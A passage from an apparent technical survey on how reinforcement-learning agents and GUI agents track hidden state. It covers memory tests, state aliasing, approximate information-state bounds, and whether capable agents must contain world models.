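To find out why agent memories fall short, Liu and colleagues ran an object-swap test on 100 pairs of histories, each involving a target file and a distractor. The two histories in a pair contained the same kinds of operation and the same mix of completed and cancelled ones, but differed in which file each result applied to. A memory that recorded only "one copy succeeded, one was cancelled" would be the same for both.

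With each of three agent memories and with the complete history, the reader gave the same answer for the target file in both members of 50 to 59 of the 100 pairs, although the correct answers differed. It got both answers right in at most two pairs.

The event was often still in memory. Liu and colleagues selected the histories in which the final notes named both files, their locations and what had happened to each. The reader was wrong in 42 of 51 cases with Mobile-Agent-v2's notes, and in 81 of 105 with another system's notes. In one case, the notes recorded that the user had cancelled copying the target and completed copying the distractor, but the reader concluded that the target was in the destination folder and missing from its source. Both conclusions were wrong, and storing more text would not have corrected them.

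The reverse check confirms that the world models use a state when they are given one. Liu and colleagues swapped the true states within 100 pairs. Every model's accuracy then fell to zero when scored against the original outcomes, but stayed at its usual level when scored against the swapped ones.

Better state tracking helped agents only a little on ordinary tasks. In AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks in working applications, Code2World predicted the results of candidate actions, and the agent chose which action to take.

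| Agent | No world model | With world model | With world model and state estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% |

The estimator raised the success rate by 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, or two to three more tasks out of 116 in each of three seeds. Every task that had succeeded before still succeeded. The seeds reused the same tasks, so the extra successes are not independent. Small gains are also to be expected if few everyday tasks depend on a hidden fact of these four kinds.

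In one of the rescued tasks, an agent had to delete a file but deleted another with a similar name. Without the estimator, the world model wrongly predicted that a search would not show the target file, so the agent declared the task complete while the file was still there. With the estimator, the model predicted that the search would show the file, and the agent went on to delete it.

### Evidence of harm in deployed systems

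That failure happened in a test and left a file undeleted. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of more serious consequences in their October 2026 review of world-model safety, which draws on 163 works. They sort evidence by how far it extends, from the model's predictions to the plans based on them, the resulting behaviour and sustained operation. For memory errors, they found results on predictions and behaviour in test environments. None of the studies they discuss establishes that memory drifts persistently in deployed world models or measures a link between such drift and harm. Their example of a robot that forgets an obstacle hidden behind something else and plans a path through it is hypothetical.

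This is an absence of evidence on a question that few people have been able to study. Wang and colleagues searched research publications, not accident records, and don't claim to have found every relevant paper. They also point out that reports on real systems often record only what the machine did. A collision may result from a forgotten obstacle, a late sensor reading, a badly specified goal or a slow brake. To tell these causes apart, investigators need a log of the system's observations, its internal state, the futures it predicted and the action it carried out.

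Models like MuZero's raise a further concern because they keep only what helps to predict rewards, values and policies. Two histories can lead to the same expected reward but differ in whether an action is safe. If the training reward doesn't reflect a hazard, such a model can discard information about the hazard without any loss in measured performance.

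## How much hidden state is worth recovering?

An agent rarely needs all the hidden state it could recover. For example, when *STORI* hid the score and the clock in Boxing, this did not visibly hurt the agents' performance. If the big world hypothesis is right, an agent cannot keep everything anyway, so it needs some way to tell which distinctions are worth the capacity they take up.

### Harmless and harmful aliasing

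Suppose an agent visits two identical-looking rooms equally often and presses either a green or a red button in each. If it cannot tell the rooms apart, it has to use the same rule in both.

| | Room 1: green / red | Room 2: green / red | Average loss per visit from merging the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best button, same return | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Same best button, different returns | 1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0 |
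| Different best buttons | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 |

Aliasing is harmful when the merged states have different best actions. If they have the same best action and the same expected return, the agent gains nothing by telling them apart.

The case in the middle row does no harm inside the rooms but can lead the agent to a worse decision earlier. Suppose that the agent first chooses which room to visit, and that getting to room 1 takes 0.3 off the reward, which lowers that room's value from 1 to 0.7. Room 2 is worth 0.2. A learner that gives both rooms their average value of 0.6 will value room 1 at 0.3 after the deduction and room 2 at 0.6, so it chooses room 2 and gets 0.5 less reward than it could have. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because once the agent visits only room 2, its estimate for the merged rooms falls to 0.2 and room 1 still looks worse. El Asri and Trischler's maze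 had the same structure, with "right" as the best action at two dead ends that gave different rewards.

### Why a coin flip can beat every fixed rule

When merged states call for different actions, the loss has no upper limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* using a deterministic environment with only two states, which look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns *R* and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses *R* and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns *R* in one state loses *R* in the other.

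With *R* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

| Agent | Discounted total reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Always takes the same action | −8 or −10, depending on where it starts |
| Flips a fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Alternates between the two actions | 10 or 8, depending on where it starts |

An agent without memory has only one observation to react to, so its only deterministic rules are to always repeat one action or always repeat the other. Under either rule, it can earn 1 at most once. It then stays in the other state, where the same action loses 1 on every step, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing actions by coin flip beats both rules because the agent keeps getting unstuck. Every gap in the table grows in proportion to *R*.

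The coin gives the agent no information about the state, and any bias in the coin lowers the agent's average reward. If the agent takes one of the actions with probability *p*, its long-run average reward is −(1 − 2*p*)², which is 0 for a fair coin and −0.64 for a coin that lands the same way nine times in ten. Alternating between the actions earns far more and needs only one bit of memory to record the last action.

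Sinha and Mahajan prove a general result behind this comparison. If an agent's rule may change from one time step to the next, randomizing brings no further benefit. In their proof, a designer picks the rule for every step in advance and observes nothing. The best achievable total is a convex function of the rule chosen at each step, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible rules, and the corners are the deterministic rules. Randomizing can help an agent whose rule has to stay fixed, but a deterministic agent that counts steps can always do at least as well.

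A good rule can be hard to find even when it uses no memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper adds that such policies can still perform fairly well in many partly observable problems. Williams and Singh studied them in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* because they considered the memory-based alternatives "notoriously expensive".

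### When an agent could act correctly but learns the wrong values

Aliasing can mislead a learner even if the agent state is good enough for perfect behaviour. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) give an example in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, using a modified version of the Tiger problem. One door leads to a treasure and the other to a tiger. Labels show the agent which door it is facing, and it can enter or swap to the other door. Both rooms are completely dark, and once inside a room the agent can never leave. It earns 1 at every step in the treasure room and nothing anywhere else. It is equally likely to start at either door or in either room.

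The agent remembers only its latest observation, which is all it needs. It should enter at the treasure door and swap at the tiger door, and in the dark its actions make no difference. But suppose that a learner evaluates the policy "always enter". One-step temporal-difference learning values each door by what it has learned about darkness, and it averages the two dark rooms together. With discount factor γ, the values are:

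| Observation | True value | One-step value | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure door | γ/(1 − γ) | γ/(2(1 − γ)) | 9 and 4.5 |
| Tiger door | 0 | γ/(2(1 − γ)) | 0 and 4.5 |
| Darkness | 1/(2(1 − γ)) | 1/(2(1 − γ)) | 5 and 5 |

Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the two sets of values the aliasing bias. At each door it is 4.5, in opposite directions.

The bias also leads to the wrong action. For any positive value *V* that a one-step learner assigns to darkness, it estimates the value of entering at the tiger door as 0.9*V* and the value of swapping first and then entering as 0.81*V*. The learner therefore prefers to enter the tiger's room, and further training won't change that preference.

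One remedy is to give the learner information that the agent lacks. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses the actions and the critic estimates their values. An asymmetric version gives the critic the true state during training, which is possible in a simulator, while the actor still receives only the agent state. The critic's value estimates can then depend on which dark room the agent is in.

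Lambrechts and colleagues compare error bounds for the two kinds of critic, each of which uses *m* real rewards before it relies on an estimate. The ordinary critic's bound contains an extra term,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\lVert \hat b_{km}-b_{km}\rVert_{\text{TV}}\;\Big|\;z_0\Big]\right\rVert_d .$$

Here *b* is the belief state given the full history, and *b̂* is the corresponding distribution given only the agent state. The inner distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The outer norm averages over the agent states *z*₀, weighted by how often they occur. For the asymmetric critic, the term is zero.

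In the Tiger problem, an agent that entered by a labelled door could be certain which room it is in, but its agent state gives each room a probability of 1/2. The distance is therefore 1/2 at every step after it enters. For *m* = 1 and γ = 0.9, this adds up to 4.5, and multiplying by the factor in front gives a bound of 90. That is 20 times the actual bias, in a problem where no return exceeds 10. The bound is useful for identifying the cause of the error, but not for estimating its size.

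The theory also assumes linear value estimates and a fixed rule for updating the agent state. Another error term, from fitting the policy's gradient, can be larger with the asymmetric critic. Even a critic that sees everything can't give the actor a missing observation when it acts, and the theory compares the actor's policy with the best policy that uses the same agent state.

### How much can a limited summary cost?

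Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from planning with an imperfect summary of history. Sinha and Mahajan state the result as

$$J^*-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big[\,\varepsilon+\gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\,\big].$$

The terms are as follows:

- *J*\* is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could earn with the full history. *J*(π) is what the agent earns with π, the best policy according to its own approximate model.
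- *ε* is the model's error in predicting the next reward. At each step it is the largest error over all histories and actions, and the bound uses the discounted average over steps.
- *δ* is the corresponding error in the probabilities of the next agent state.
- *ρ*(*V*) measures how much the model's values *V* differ between agent states. If *δ* adds up the absolute differences in probability, *ρ*(*V*) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values.

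A summary for which *ε* and *δ* are both zero is an information state. If they are small, it is an approximate information state.

The two problems above show how much the bound's accuracy can vary. In the two-state problem with a known starting state, an agent with the full history always knows which state it is in. An agent without memory has a single agent state, so *δ* is zero. Its model predicts a reward of 0 for both actions when the true reward is 1 or −1, so *ε* = 1. In the Tiger problem, the next observation is always predictable, so *δ* is again zero. The model predicts a reward of 0.5 in the dark when the true reward is 0 or 1. The error is therefore 0.5 at every step after the first, and the discounted average error is 0.45.

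| Problem (γ = 0.9) | *ε* | *δ* | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, no memory | 1 | 0 | 20 | 18 or 20 |
| Tiger, latest observation only | 0.45 | 0 | 9 | 2.03 |

In the two-state problem, both actions have the same value in the model, and an agent that picks the wrong one loses exactly as much as the bound allows. In the Tiger problem, an agent that plans in the approximate model enters at both doors and loses less than a quarter of the bound. Yang (2023), in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments*, questions whether bounds of this kind are tight or lead to good performance in practice. These two examples suggest that the answer depends on the problem.

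Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give a guarantee for an agent that also has to learn. The agent uses a form of Q-learning with one table entry for each action in each agent state. The entries start at the highest possible value, and every update adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats the action, so the agent keeps trying actions it knows little about. Its planning horizon grows in proportion to the fifth root of elapsed time.

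With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's long-run average reward λ satisfies

$$\lambda_*-\lambda\le 4\,\overline{\Delta}_\tau,\qquad \Delta_{\tau'}=\max_{z,a}\Big(\sup_{h\to z}Q_*(h,a)-\inf_{h\to z}Q_*(h,a)\Big).$$

λ\* is the best average reward that any policy could achieve. The distortion Δ is the most that the optimal value *Q*\* of an action can differ between two histories *h* that end in the same agent state *z*. It depends on the planning horizon τ′ = 1/(1 − γ), and the bar denotes the largest Δ over all horizons τ′ ≥ τ. Here τ is the averaging time of the best policy that acts on the agent state alone. It is the smallest number for which, after any history, that policy's expected average reward over the next *T* steps is within τ/*T* of its long-run level.

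If the distortion is 0.01, the agent eventually comes within 0.04 of the best possible reward per step. Dong and colleagues show that in some environments even the best policy based on the agent state loses at least the full distortion, so no guarantee of this form could lower the 0.04 to less than 0.01. Some standard planning methods can lose nearly τ times the distortion, where τ is the averaging time. If τ is 50, that is nearly 0.5 per step.

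The number of hidden states in the environment does not appear in the guarantee. In one test, an agent ran a service station and recorded only whether a customer was present. The arrival rate of new customers depended on the longest service time among the last twelve customers. Each customer paid $1, and fast service cost $0.50 per step. The best policy was always to use fast service, so the agent could ignore the twelve hidden service times. The agent eventually earned more by learning that its choices affected future arrivals. Two simpler agents never moved away from slow service.

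But a guarantee for any environment can be too loose to be useful in a particular one. In the two-state problem, with rewards rescaled to 0 and 1, the distortion is 1, so the bound on the agent's loss is 4 per step, even though the agent cannot lose more than 1. The guarantee does not apply to the Tiger problem, because an agent locked in the wrong room never gets back to the long-run average, so no averaging time exists.

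### What a longer memory costs

A longer memory reduces distortion but gives the agent more to learn. For the case of zero distortion, Dong and colleagues bound the total reward lost over *T* steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, by

$$\big(\sqrt{SA}+\tau\big)\,T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau^5,$$

where *S* is the number of agent states and *A* the number of actions. The main memory term, divided by *T*, is √(*SA*)/*T*<sup>1/5</sup> per step. Each extra bit of memory doubles *S*, and keeping this term at the same level then takes 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7, times as many steps. Ten extra bits take about 34 million times as many. This is an upper bound for a learner that treats every agent state separately. A neural network can share what it learns between similar histories, though it needs parameters to process the longer input and data to train them.

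A longer memory also offers more chances to find patterns that aren't there. Suppose a lock rolls a four-sided die at each push and opens the door on one of the four faces. Each push costs 0.3 and opening the door earns 1, so an average push loses 0.05. The agent also remembers which of 32 equally common pictures was hanging beside the door. After ten pushes with each picture, the door will have opened at least four times with about seven of them. Pushing looks profitable with those seven, so an agent that trusts its records will keep pushing when it sees them and lose an average of 0.05 each time.

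*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) sorts learned summaries by what they must preserve. Each row of the table allows fewer mergers than the one above it.

| The summary must preserve | Two histories that it must keep apart |
|---|---|
| The optimal value of every action | One in which the best button is green and one in which it is red |
| The expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's own next value | One that leads to a reward of 0.9 now and one that leads to 1 a step later, even if discounting makes them equally good |
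| The expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation | One that leads to blue wallpaper and one that leads to green, even if the colour never matters |

For a single fixed task, preserving the optimal values is enough. The stricter conditions give a learner more to train on, since it receives an observation at every step but may wait a long time for a reward. The middle condition is a compromise. Predicting the next summary isn't enough on its own, because a summary that never changes is perfectly predictable. Ni and colleagues prove that a summary that predicts the next summary and gives the correct optimal values also predicts the expected reward, which equals an action's value minus the discounted value of what follows. An ordinary value-learning agent therefore needs only one additional loss, for predicting the next summary.

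The common forms of that loss are exact only if the history determines the next observation. When hidden state still makes that observation unpredictable, they overestimate the error the learner is trying to reduce.

Sinha and Mahajan describe a related method that adds losses to a recurrent network's usual training to reduce *ε* and *δ* directly. It significantly improved both Q-learning and actor-critic agents in the larger tasks of MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Adding the same losses to an asymmetric actor-critic method produced no measurable improvement.

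### Must a capable agent model the hidden state anyway?

The results above suggest that an agent can do well while ignoring most of its environment. The theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* appears to conflict with them, because it shows how to extract the environment's transition probabilities from a capable agent's behaviour.

The proof estimates the probability *p* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* from the agent's choices between two bets. If the agent's first action is "left", it succeeds if at most *k* of its next *n* uses of *a* in *s* lead to *s′*. If its first action is "right", it succeeds if more than *k* do. The first action therefore indicates which result the agent treats as more likely. Raising *k* until the agent switches from "right" to "left" gives *k*/*n* as an estimate of *p*.

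The agent may randomize and need not be perfect. If it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − *d* times the best possible probability, for some *d* below 1/2, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-d)}{1-2d}.$$

For *p* = 0.25, *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.1, that is about 0.019.

The same bound holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even if all states look identical. After placing its bet, the agent can act at random. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that each is reachable from every other, so a random walk eventually uses *a* in *s* as often as the goal requires. The agent needs to know *p* and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to know which state it is in. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell. The theorem therefore doesn't show that capable agents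 track hidden state. As the paper notes, the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

The most important assumption is that the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state produces the same observation could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The paper leaves open which probabilities one could recover when goals refer to observations.

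Armstrong's equivalence between chance and hidden state shows that some hidden state can't be recovered. An agent can't distinguish the lock that rolls a die from the one that reads a hidden list, although a push succeeds with probability 1/4 in the first and 0 or 1 in the second. The agent's best behaviour is also the same with both locks for goals such as "open the door five times in twenty pushes", so its behaviour couldn't reveal which probabilities are correct. If the goals referred to positions in the list, the agent would need to know which lock it had, but it couldn't learn this from its observations.

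How much hidden state an agent has to model therefore depends on its goals, just as value equivalence depends on the policies and functions used to test for it.
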